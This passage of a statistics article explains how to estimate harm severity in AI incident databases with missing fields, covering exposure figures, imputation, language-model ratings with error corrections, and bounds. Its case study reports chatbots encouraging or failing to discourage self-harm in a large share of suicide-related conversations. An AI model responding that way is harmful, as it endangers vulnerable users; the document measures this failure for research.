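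Courts and official investigators are best placed to obtain the exact model version, and they mostly deal with serious cases. Records with a known version may therefore contain too large a share of severe harms, as records with a known severity can. If so, an analyst who drops every record without a version will overestimate how severe a typical incident is, even if the severity field is complete.

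### Where exposure figures come from

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an analyst has to choose the exposure measure as part of the question, not add it afterwards as a correction. Companies usually have the best exposure data. One study the paper discusses used Waymo's own mileage data to compare 7.14 million miles driven by its robotaxis, with no human driver on board, with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues don't think relying on company data invalidates such studies, but they want the methods to be transparent and independent researchers to repeat the work where they can. They also note that it can take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in rare, severe outcomes. Splitting the miles by software version makes this harder, since a company may replace a version long before it has travelled that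 far.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the amount of use from several sources. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 automated driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 in NHTSA's data. They estimated the distance driven at 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, using industry totals, Waymo's announcements and a rough figure for Waymo's share of the industry. Crashes nearly doubled, but the estimated rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

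Part of that fall may come from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor automated driving crashes and of crashes that another company had already reported. But the rule change is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the 2025 data would have to be missing about 740 crashes for the rate to have stayed at 9.4. The estimate also combines every company and software version, so it can't show whether any particular system improved.

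### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case study concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations involved an AI system encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and compared 2024 with 2025.

They first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, and it found 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The model also estimated how many harms each entry described, for a total of 2 in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of one event. One reported an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The remaining ten entries in 2025 were a third composite story,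 three reports of safety tests and six entries about individual people. The increase is therefore threefold if an analyst counts only entries about individual people, sixfold if they count all matching entries, and at least 5,000-fold if they count estimated harms.

Because so few of these conversations reach the news, Mengesha and colleagues built a separate estimate from published figures. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and took the roughly 18% who were in the United States. They then scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.

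They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They added up the months to get the total exposure, about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The estimate of how many conversations went badly is based on OpenAI's published comparisons of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It assumes that everyone used ChatGPT's default model and that other companies' chatbots performed equally well.

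| Period | OpenAI model whose results they used | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | GPT-4o | About 60% |
| August to September 2025 | GPT-5, first release | About 20% |
| October to December 2025 | GPT-5, updated | About 8% |

The results were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its 2024 level. The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives nearly the right answer. The share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

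The fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's three percentages. A constant error in the 0.15% figure or the US share of users affects harm and exposure equally, so it cancels out. Growth in use matters only because it puts more of the year's conversations in the months after GPT-5 appeared.

The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are much less reliable than the direction of change. OpenAI's percentages describe challenging conversations, and its models presumably do better in ordinary ones, so both totals are probably too high. OpenAI published no comparable figures for models before GPT-4o, and gave some results only as graphs or relative changes. Models can do worse in long conversations, although the newer ones have improved. Some users choose a model other than the default.

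Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", which means exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. A trend is "escalating" if harm per exposure is growing and exposure is not falling. They drew many random values around each estimate to allow for uncertainty, with 95% of the harm values within a factor of 2 of the estimate and 95% of the exposure values within a factor of 1.5. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

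Under the paper's own assumptions, which could be wrong, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is above 80%, not 58.6%. Applying the paper's formulas to its rounded figures gives a clear fall in harm per exposure in about 82% of the draws and a clear rise in about 14%. The 58.6% is lower because the method subtracts the second percentage from the first as a penalty for doubt about the direction. It then divides the result, a little under 70%, between mitigating and escalating, and calls the rest unclassifiable.

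The most doubtful assumption is that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who often use companion chatbots such as Character.AI. Character.AI's monthly users grew from 28 million to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. An average dominated by ChatGPT could improve even if the problem were getting worse on companion chatbots.

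Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, even though there were seven times as many users by then. If use grew steadily during 2025, the weekly number peaked at roughly 150,000 in July, just before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. If only ChatGPT improved and every other chatbot still gave undesired responses 60% of the time, the December figure would be about 105,000.

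## Filling in blanks with weights, imputation and language models

An analyst can use the recorded fields to estimate what the blank ones would have contained. Statisticians usually do this by giving some complete records more weight than others, or by filling in the incomplete records several times. Both methods assume that severity is missing at random (MAR), meaning that among incidents with the same recorded details, severe ones are as likely to have a blank severity field as minor ones. In a newer approach, a language model reads the reports of each incident and rates its severity.

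### Weighting the complete records

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents from two kinds of source, and severity is missing from 53 of them.

| Source | Incidents | Severity recorded | Severe | Not severe | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police or court records | 40 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| User complaints | 60 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 45 |
| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **27** | **20** | **53** |

In complete-case analysis, 27 of the 47 incidents with complete records are severe, or 57%. If data are missing at random (MAR) within each kind of source, this estimate is too high, because incidents from police and court records are more often severe and make up 68% of the complete records but only 40% of the database.

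*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the mix. The analyst first estimates the chance that severity was recorded, which is 32/40 = 0.8 for police and court records and 15/60 = 0.25 for complaints. Each complete record then gets a weight of one divided by that chance, so 1.25 or 4. A complaint with a known severity therefore represents itself and three others. The weighted share is

$$\frac{24 \times 1.25 + 3 \times 4}{32 \times 1.25 + 15 \times 4} = \frac{42}{100} = 42\%.$$

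When there are several recorded variables, many combinations of their values contain too few incidents for this kind of counting. Analysts then usually estimate each incident's chance with a logistic regression, and the result depends on that model being roughly right.

Very large weights make the estimate unstable. If the compilers had recorded severity for only one of the 60 complaints, that record would have a weight of 60, and the estimate would be 30% if the complaint was minor and 90% if it was severe. A common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each record's weight. It is about 34 for the 47 complete records in the table, but would be less than 3 in the example with one complete complaint. Capping the weight at 10 would narrow the two possible estimates to 60% and 80%, but only by giving most of the total weight back to the police and court records.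 If no complaint had a recorded severity, weighting could not give an overall estimate.

### Filling in the blanks several times

*Multiple imputation* replaces each blank with a plausible value, repeats this to produce several complete tables, and analyses each one. With only 15 known severities among the complaints, the true rate of severe incidents there could easily be 10% or 30% instead of 20%. The software therefore draws a rate from the plausible range, uses it to fill in the blanks at random, and draws a new rate for the next table. Five rounds might go like this:

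| Table | Severe among the 8 police and court blanks | Severe among the 45 complaint blanks | Total severe out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 47 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 37 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 48 |

Rubin's rules combine the results. For $m$ tables with estimates $Q_j$ and variances $U_j$, the combined estimate $\bar{Q}$ is the average of the $Q_j$, here 42%. Its variance is

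$$T = \bar{U} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) B, \qquad B = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Q_j - \bar{Q})^2 .$$

$\bar{U}$ is the average of the $U_j$ and reflects ordinary sampling error. $B$ measures how much the answer changes from table to table because of the blanks, and $1/m$ allows for using only a few tables. In the example, $\bar{U}$ is 0.00241 and $B$ is 0.00305, so $T$ is 0.00607 and the standard error is 7.8 percentage points. A single filled-in table would have given a standard error of about 4.9 points. With so many blanks, an analyst would normally use dozens of tables instead of five.

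$\bar{U}$ measures the uncertainty from treating the 100 incidents as a sample from a larger number of incidents. An analyst who only wants the share in this database can set $\bar{U}$ to zero, which leaves a standard error of 6.0 points.

The imputation model has to include every variable in the later analysis, including the outcome. Suppose 60% of severe incidents and 20% of minor ones lead to lawsuits, the two kinds are equally common, and severity is blank for a random half of each. If the software fills in severity without using lawsuits, the filled-in records will show a lawsuit rate of 40% for both kinds. Adding the complete records brings the rates to 50% and 30%, so the difference shrinks from 40 points to 20. Leaving lawsuits out of the model assumes they are unrelated to severity, so they should be included even though it may seem circular to guess severity from lawsuits and then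 study how severity affects them.

### Variables that make MAR more believable

MAR is more believable when the recorded variables explain both how severe an incident was and whether anyone recorded its severity. Five such variables are especially useful for AI incidents.

| Variable | Why it may matter |
|---|---|
| Sector | Police record road injuries, while a bank may keep its customers' losses confidential |
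| Source type | A court filing usually describes harm in more detail than a social media post |
| Reporter | A doctor knows more about an injury than a company that has only the car's data |
| Country | Databases that rely on English-language news may hear only of the worst incidents elsewhere |
| Date | Recent incidents have had less follow-up, and reporting rules change |

A variable that predicts blanks but is unrelated to severity makes the weights more uneven without reducing bias. The variables also need to be recorded. For incidents in the AI Incident Database, an analyst may have to code the sector and country from the articles or take them from AIAAIC.

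Even all five may not be enough, for example if a bank settles its largest losses confidentially. Severity would then be missing not at random (MNAR), and the analyst would have to assume how strongly an incident's severity affects whether it is left blank.

### Three shortcuts that fail

Simpler ways of filling in severity can give very different answers for the same 100 incidents.

| Method | Share severe | Apparent standard error |
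|---|---|---|
| Drop the blanks | 57% | 7.2 points |
| Fill in the overall average | 57% | 3.4 points |
| Treat blanks as not severe | 27% | 4.4 points |
| Multiple imputation | 42% | 7.8 points |

Replacing each missing value with the average of the observed ones keeps the bias of complete-case analysis and makes the result look twice as precise, because the software treats the 53 identical entries as observed data. Using a separate average for each source would correct the estimate to 42%, but the standard error would still be too small.

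Treating blanks as zero, as MIT's tracker in effect does, means assuming that nobody was seriously hurt unless serious harm was recorded. Mengesha and colleagues list this among four basic problems with raw incident counts.

The third shortcut is to treat blanks in an explanatory variable as an extra category, "unknown", which many analysts do to keep every record in a regression. Suppose developers A and B each have 200 incidents, and severity depends only on the source. The source is blank for half the incidents, by chance.

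| Source | Severe, developer A | Severe, developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Police or court records | 15 of 20 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| User complaints | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Unknown | 31 of 100 (31%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

The developers have the same share of severe incidents wherever the source is known. In the "unknown" row, B's share is twice as high because more of its incidents came from police and court records. A linear regression with all three categories can't adjust for that, so it would estimate that B's incidents are 20 percentage points more likely to be severe. Dropping the records with an unknown source would give the correct difference of zero.

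### Language models as a form of imputation

A language model that records a death reported in an article is extracting a fact, but if the article doesn't say how badly anyone was hurt, any severity rating the model gives is imputed from the text. When a database puts both kinds of rating in the same column, readers can't tell from the column which ones were imputed.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described how MIT's AI Incident Tracker produced its ratings. In response to a first request, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarised the incident, identified the reported harms and classified the risks. In response to a second, it rated the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The model therefore could not correct for a harm in the second step if it had missed it in the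 first.

The tool also judged whether the reports contained enough information and gave each incident a confidence rating. Giudici and colleagues used June 2026 data with columns for confidence and for notes on missing information, but they left both columns out of their severity calculations. An analyst could use these columns to turn doubtful ratings of 1 back into blanks. But one confidence rating per incident is a crude guide, because a report can be clear about injuries and vague about money.

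In early spot checks, severity ratings seemed to differ from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius found that this happened more often for qualitative harms than quantitative ones, and that sparse or inconsistent reports explained some of the larger disagreements.

Small rating errors can noticeably change the count of severe incidents, which are those rated 4 or higher. Suppose 100 incidents should be rated 3 and 20 should be rated 4, but the model gives one in ten of each group the other rating. It wrongly counts ten incidents as severe and misses two that are, so the count rises from 20 to 28.

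### How well the ratings agree with human ones

MIT claims that the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, but the article supporting this claim is still forthcoming. The published evidence is a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers each rated the severity of ten types of harm in ten incidents, for 100 ratings per reviewer, and then agreed on a final set of ratings. The researchers compared eight language models' ratings with that set.

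The two reviewers' agreement on severity had a weighted kappa of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models did at least as well, but matching two experts who often disagree is a weak test. However, kappa can exaggerate disagreement when most ratings are the same. If two people each call 5 of 100 incidents severe and choose 2 of the same ones, they agree on 94% of incidents, but their ordinary kappa is only 0.37.

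The comparison may also favour the models, because a consensus that two people reach after discussion should contain fewer careless errors than either person's first ratings and so be easier to agree with. Ten incidents are far too few to show how often a model misses a severe one. The tracker's front page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, still lists a systematic validation study as unfinished.

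The pilot also measured whether each model gave the same answers when run three times. Across the five classification tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent 69% of the time. Variation between runs resembles the variation between tables in multiple imputation, but it doesn't capture all the uncertainty, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

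Mengesha and colleagues tested their language-model search on two topics. For autonomous vehicle injuries, the average kappa on whether an incident fully matched was 0.69 between the model and humans, and 0.56 between humans. But on the narrower question of whether the relevant injury or damage had occurred, agreement was lower between the model and humans (0.51) than between humans (0.80). The researchers warn that three or four raters per topic are too few to show that the model is as good as a person.

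### Rules that leave unsupported fields unknown

Some researchers instruct their models not to guess. Mengesha and colleagues let their model answer "indeterminate" and told it to choose that over "false" in uncertain cases. In their study of company disclosures, Allmendinger and colleagues required their model to support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the incident's records or articles. A label was void if its quotation was not in the text. If no passage supported a value, the model had to enter "unknown" rather than infer one from general knowledge.

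In one of their cases, an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers. The model listed Amazon as the deployer, with a supporting quotation, but marked the provider as unknown because the articles didn't include the robot's manufacturer. A model allowed to guess might well have listed Amazon as the provider too.

On 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92. Allmendinger and colleagues coded the type of harm but not its severity, so this figure isn't directly comparable with MIT's 0.31. Their rules would also work for severity. A model could record "one death" with the sentence that reports it, and leave the financial loss unknown.

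A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be false. For example, the rules count a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. Requiring quotations also leaves more fields blank, and incidents with little press coverage probably have more than their share of these blanks. An analyst can see the blanks but still has to deal with them.

Agreement with human coders can't show whether a rating is true if the humans read the same articles. MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports. Suppose the first reports of a crash mention only damage to the car, but a passenger had gone to hospital. Two experts and a language model could all give the lowest rating for physical harm and be wrong. Measuring how often ratings are wrong requires better evidence for at least some incidents, such as medical records or an official investigation.

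### Correcting for known error rates

If an analyst knows how often a model makes mistakes, they can correct its total without knowing which labels are wrong. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of severe incidents that the model labels severe, and *specificity* is the fraction of other incidents that it labels not severe. The observed share of severe incidents mixes correct labels with false alarms:

$$\text{observed share} = \text{true share} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

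Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It labels 80 of the severe incidents and 90 of the other 900 as severe, so the observed share is 17%. The correction gives (0.17 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7 = 10%. The errors also make trends look smaller. If the true share doubled to 20%, the observed share would rise only from 17% to 24%.

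*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is 33% for the error rates in the example, so a model with those rates would overstate the share of severe incidents when they are fairly rare.

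The analyst has to estimate the error rates from incidents whose true severity is known, which adds uncertainty. Write $a$ for sensitivity, $b$ for specificity, $\hat{p}$ for the corrected share and $n$ for the number of incidents the model labelled. If the analyst has checked $m_1$ severe and $m_0$ other incidents, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p_{\text{obs}}(1-p_{\text{obs}})}{n} + (1-\hat{p})^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0} + \hat{p}^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}{(a+b-1)^2}.$$

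Checking 50 severe and 50 non-severe incidents gives the 10% estimate a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because 90% of the incidents are not severe. Checking 200 non-severe incidents instead of 50 would reduce the standard error to 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to decide which kind of incident needs more checking.

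The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the model's labels then contain almost no information about severity. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.75, a one-point error in the observed share changes the corrected share by 20 points. The formula can also give impossible results. If the model in the earlier example had labelled only 7% of incidents severe, the corrected share would be −4%, which could mean that the specificity estimate doesn't apply to those incidents.

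Error rates often change from one set of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 checked pairs of points from different peer reviews to estimate how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two points were similar. Sensitivity was 61/70 and specificity 91/94, high enough for a stable correction. But applying the correction to all 65,704 pairs meant assuming that both rates were the same throughout, which the paper lists as a limitation.

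A language model may detect severe harm more reliably when the press covers a company in detail. Suppose 10% of developer A's incidents and 15% of developer B's are severe. The model's specificity is 0.9 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for A and only 0.5 for B. The model would then label 18% of A's incidents and 16% of B's as severe. If the analyst corrects both figures with the average sensitivity of 0.7, the results are 13% for A and 10% for B, so A looks worse even though a smaller share of its incidents is severe.

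*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data, when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In simulations, applying the same correction to two models could be worse than making no correction. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each group before relying on a comparison.

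An alternative is to check a random sample of the incidents under study and adjust for the model's average error on that sample. Suppose the model labels 17% of all incidents and 19% of the sample severe, but investigators find that 12% of the sample is severe. The model's figure for the sample is 7 percentage points too high, so a simple version of the estimate is 17 − 7 = 10%. This method is more stable when the model is poor, but each developer needs its own sample. Lee and colleagues found that such methods can be biased if the checked cases differ from the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

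Corrections also can't recover a category that a model never uses. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, studied 6,639 incidents labelled by type of security risk. One classifier never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the hand-checked incidents belonged there, and adjusting its counts couldn't show how many there were. A severity tracker without an "unknown" option has the same problem, since its ratings alone can't show how many incidents were impossible to rate.

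## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for what remains unknown

Weighting, imputation and corrected language-model ratings all depend on an assumption about the incidents with no recorded severity. An analyst can also do a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under other assumptions, or calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest results consistent with the recorded data.

### The widest possible range

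Suppose a database has $N$ records, of which $k$ describe incidents known to be severe and $m$ have a blank severity field. The true share of severe incidents, $p$, is lowest if none of the blanks is severe and highest if all of them are:

$$\frac{k}{N} \le p \le \frac{k+m}{N}.$$

Of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's 2022 summary, 11 were known to be serious or fatal and 294 had no recorded severity. The serious or fatal share was therefore between 2.8% and 77.8%. Complete-case analysis gives 11.2%.

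Manski (2026) gives the general form of these bounds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* and shows that their width equals the share of missing values, here 75 percentage points. Unlike a confidence interval, the bounds do not narrow as reports accumulate if three-quarters of the new reports also lack a severity.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether such wide ranges are useful. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case approach to surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later thought the results too wide to be useful. Whether a range is too wide depends on the number of blanks. Of the 1,520 automated driving crashes that Li and colleagues studied, 32 were known to have caused a moderate injury or worse and only 43 had missing or invalid data, so between 2.1% and 4.9% caused such an injury. For the driver-assistance crashes,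 the bounds mainly show that any narrower range comes from assumptions, not the data.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

An analyst might assume that the blanks are no more severe than the completed records. At most 11.2% of the 294 blanks, or 33 crashes, would then be serious or fatal, and the overall share would be between 2.8% and 11.2%. This assumption is reasonable for road crashes, but not for a bank that settles its largest losses confidentially. For the bank's data, the analyst could assume that the blanks are no *less* severe, which makes the complete-case figure the lower limit instead of the upper one.

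Economists used the same reasoning early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when hardly anyone had taken a test. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) first found a range more than 98 percentage points wide for the share of people infected in each of three places. The ranges narrowed once the researchers assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) combined a similar assumption with limits on how often tests missed an infection. This was enough to show that by mid-April 2020 the virus was killing a much larger fraction of infected people in Italy than influenza does. An assumption about the direction of the bias can therefore answer some questions even when its size is unknown.

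The same method can allow for errors in the completed fields. Suppose companies never exaggerate an injury, but when they fill in the severity field, they correctly identify only 70% to 95% of serious or fatal crashes. The 98 completed reports would then include between 11.6 and 15.7 such crashes, instead of the 11 recorded. If the share of serious or fatal crashes is no higher in the blank reports than this corrected share in the completed ones, the overall share is between 3.0% and 16.0%.

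The range also narrows if some fields are known to be blank for reasons unrelated to severity. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to an HIV survey in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection. If half of the 294 blank severities were missing for such reasons, about 16.5 of those 147 crashes would be serious or fatal, the same share as in the completed reports. The range for all 392 would narrow to between 7.0% and 44.5%. The analyst doesn't have to know which blanks are unrelated to severity. In *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) need only a limit on the proportion of blanks that are informative.

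Analysts can also narrow the range by combining groups that should have the same true share. In an example from Manski, the records of three doctors put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%, where all three ranges overlap. An analyst could do the same with crash reports that a company assigned to its staff at random, treating each employee's reports as a group. If the ranges didn't overlap, the assumption of equal shares would be wrong.

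Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range of possible values.

Bounds can also hide useful evidence if an analyst reports nothing else. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can give the same bounds on an average effect even when only one contains clear evidence of an effect in some subgroup. For example, the bounds on the difference between two carmakers might include zero nationally, while complete hospital records in one state show a clear difference there. The analyst should report both results.

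### Estimating how severe the blanks are

Between the two extremes, the share of severe incidents depends on $q$, the fraction of blanks that are severe:

$$p = \frac{k + mq}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this a *pattern-mixture* model, because it describes the completed and blank records separately and then mixes them. To choose values of $q$, an analyst can multiply the odds of severity among the completed records by a number $\lambda$:

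$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \lambda \times \frac{k}{N-m-k}.$$

Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, call $\lambda$ the informative missingness odds ratio. A value of 1 means severe harm is as common among the records with blank severity fields as among the completed ones. For the 2022 crashes, the observed odds are 11/87.

| Odds multiplier, $\lambda$ | Blanks that are serious or fatal | Number out of 294 | Share of all 392 crashes |
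|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 4 | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 9 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 17 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 33 | 11.2% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 59 | 17.9% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 99 | 28.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 294 | 77.8% |

Limiting $q$ directly can decide the answer in advance, though it seems simpler than limiting $\lambda$. If an analyst assumed that at least 10% of the blanks were severe, the overall share could never be below 7.5%, even if none of the completed reports described a severe crash. Stoye makes this criticism of *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, which assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Under that assumption, the upper limit on the infection rate could never fall below 40%, whatever the test results were. A limit on $\lambda$ avoids this problem because $q$ then changes with the observed share.

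Using odds also prevents impossible results, because no value of $\lambda$ can imply fewer severe crashes than companies have already recorded. By contrast, if an analyst assumes that companies record severity five times as often for severe crashes as for others ($r_1/r_0 = 5$), the true number of severe crashes would be 9.7, but companies have already recorded 11.

The same multiplier, $\lambda$, also describes how the odds of a blank depend on severity. *Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions* defines it both as a ratio of the odds of the outcome and as a ratio of the odds of a blank, which are equal when there are only two outcomes. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the odds that the severity is blank are half as high for severe crashes as for others.

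Most people find it easier to think about what the missing values might be than about why they are missing. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* therefore uses a pattern-mixture model, whose assumptions regulators and trial statisticians found easier to understand. For the crash data, an analyst could ask experienced investigators how many of 100 air bag deployments with no injury information probably caused a serious injury, and convert each answer to a value of $\lambda$.

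### Tipping points

A *tipping point* is the value of an unknown at which the conclusion changes. Suppose a regulator will investigate if at least 5% of the crashes were serious or fatal. For any threshold $t$, the tipping point is

$$q^* = \frac{tN - k}{m}.$$

With $t$ = 5%, $q^*$ is 2.9%. The overall share is below 5% only if at most 8 of the 294 crashes with severity left blank were serious or fatal, since 9 would bring the total to 20 crashes, or 5.1%. In terms of odds, $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.24.

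The next step is to judge whether so few of the blanks could be severe. Several kinds of evidence help:

- **Why the crash was reportable.** In 2022 a company had to report a driver-assistance crash if a vehicle needed towing, even if nobody was hurt. Many of the blanks also seem to come from automatic air bag alerts. Both suggest that the blanks were milder than the completed reports.
- **Who else would have known.** Police and newspapers usually find out about deaths, so most severe crashes among the blanks would be serious injuries.
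- **Similar crashes with known outcomes.** Police or hospital records could show how often an air bag deployment causes a serious injury.
- **The recorded fields.** Rubinstein and colleagues suggest using these to predict outcomes for both the blank and the completed records. If speed, road type and vehicle damage predicted nearly the same severity in both groups, a $\lambda$ of 0.24 would require some unrecorded factor with a much stronger influence.

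On this evidence, the share could well be above or below 5%, and the regulator shouldn't rely on the complete-case figure of 11.2%. A share above 30% is much harder to believe, because 36% of the reports with severity left blank would have to be serious or fatal, over three times the rate in the completed reports.

Finding some of the missing values can make a doubtful conclusion secure. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* compared deaths among people with chronic lung disease who used a three-drug inhaler or a two-drug one. In the original data, the difference would have lost statistical significance if the three-drug patients' risk of death had been 6 to 7 times higher after they withdrew than before. This was possible, since sick patients do leave trials. After the researchers traced most of the missing patients, leaving 30 whose survival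 was unknown, the risk would have had to be more than 220 times higher.

Few registry studies report tipping points. Eriksson (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, reviewed 61 studies that used patients' own reports of their health. None reported a tipping point, and 24 didn't state how they had handled missing data, even though the review included only studies that discussed it.

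### Selection models

A *selection model* tries to estimate the bias from the data instead of assuming a range for it. The version associated with the economist James Heckman has one equation for whether a field gets filled in and another for the outcome:

$$R = 1 \text{ if } a + bz + u > 0, \qquad S = 1 \text{ if } c + e > 0.$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the record includes the severity, and $S$ is 1 if the incident was severe. The terms $u$ and $e$ stand for everything unrecorded that affects $R$ and $S$, respectively, and both equations can also include recorded fields. If $u$ and $e$ are correlated, severity is missing not at random (MNAR). The variable $z$ must affect whether someone records the severity but be unrelated to the severity itself.

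Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 crash reports to each of two clerks. The more diligent clerk finds the severity of 900 crashes, of which 90 (10%) are severe. The other finds it for 300, of which 60 (20%) are severe. Random assignment means the true share of severe crashes should be about the same for both clerks, so the gap suggests that severity is easier to determine for severe crashes.

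If the diligent clerk would also have found every crash the other clerk found, the extra effort added 600 crashes, of which 30 (5%) were severe. The last 100 crashes were even harder to find out about. If between 0% and 5% of them were severe, the true share is between 9.0% and 9.5%. A selection model extrapolates in a similar way, using an assumed shape for the distribution of $u$ and $e$. Without a variable like the clerk, the estimated bias would depend entirely on that assumed shape.

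Researchers have applied selection models to HIV surveys in which many people refuse a test. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* explains that people who know they have HIV may see no need for another test, while those who suspect it may fear disclosure. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer as $z$, because some interviewers are better at persuading people and the survey's design probably determines who interviews whom. This choice of $z$ would fail if organisers sent their most persuasive interviewers to the districts with the most HIV.

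*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* compares several methods on one survey of women. Some of the models use a food gift voucher rather than the interviewer as $z$.

| Method | Women with HIV | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases only | 27% | 26–28% |
| Imputation | 28% | 28–29% |
| Selection model, interviewer, normal distribution | 35% | 31–39% |
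| Selection model, voucher, normal distribution | 33% | 23–42% |
| Selection model, voucher, another distribution | 39% | 31–47% |

Imputation hardly changed the estimate, because it assumes that the recorded fields explain who refuses. All the selection models gave higher estimates. But with the voucher as $z$, changing only the assumed distribution moved the estimate from 33% to 39%, and there are no data on the women who refused that could show which distribution is right.

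Good candidates for $z$ are rare in AI incident records. The quality of a car's telemetry affects whether its maker learns about injuries, but cars with better telemetry may also be newer and protect people better. A reminder letter sent to a random half of the companies would be a much better choice, since it couldn't affect how badly anyone was hurt.

### Putting probabilities on the multiplier

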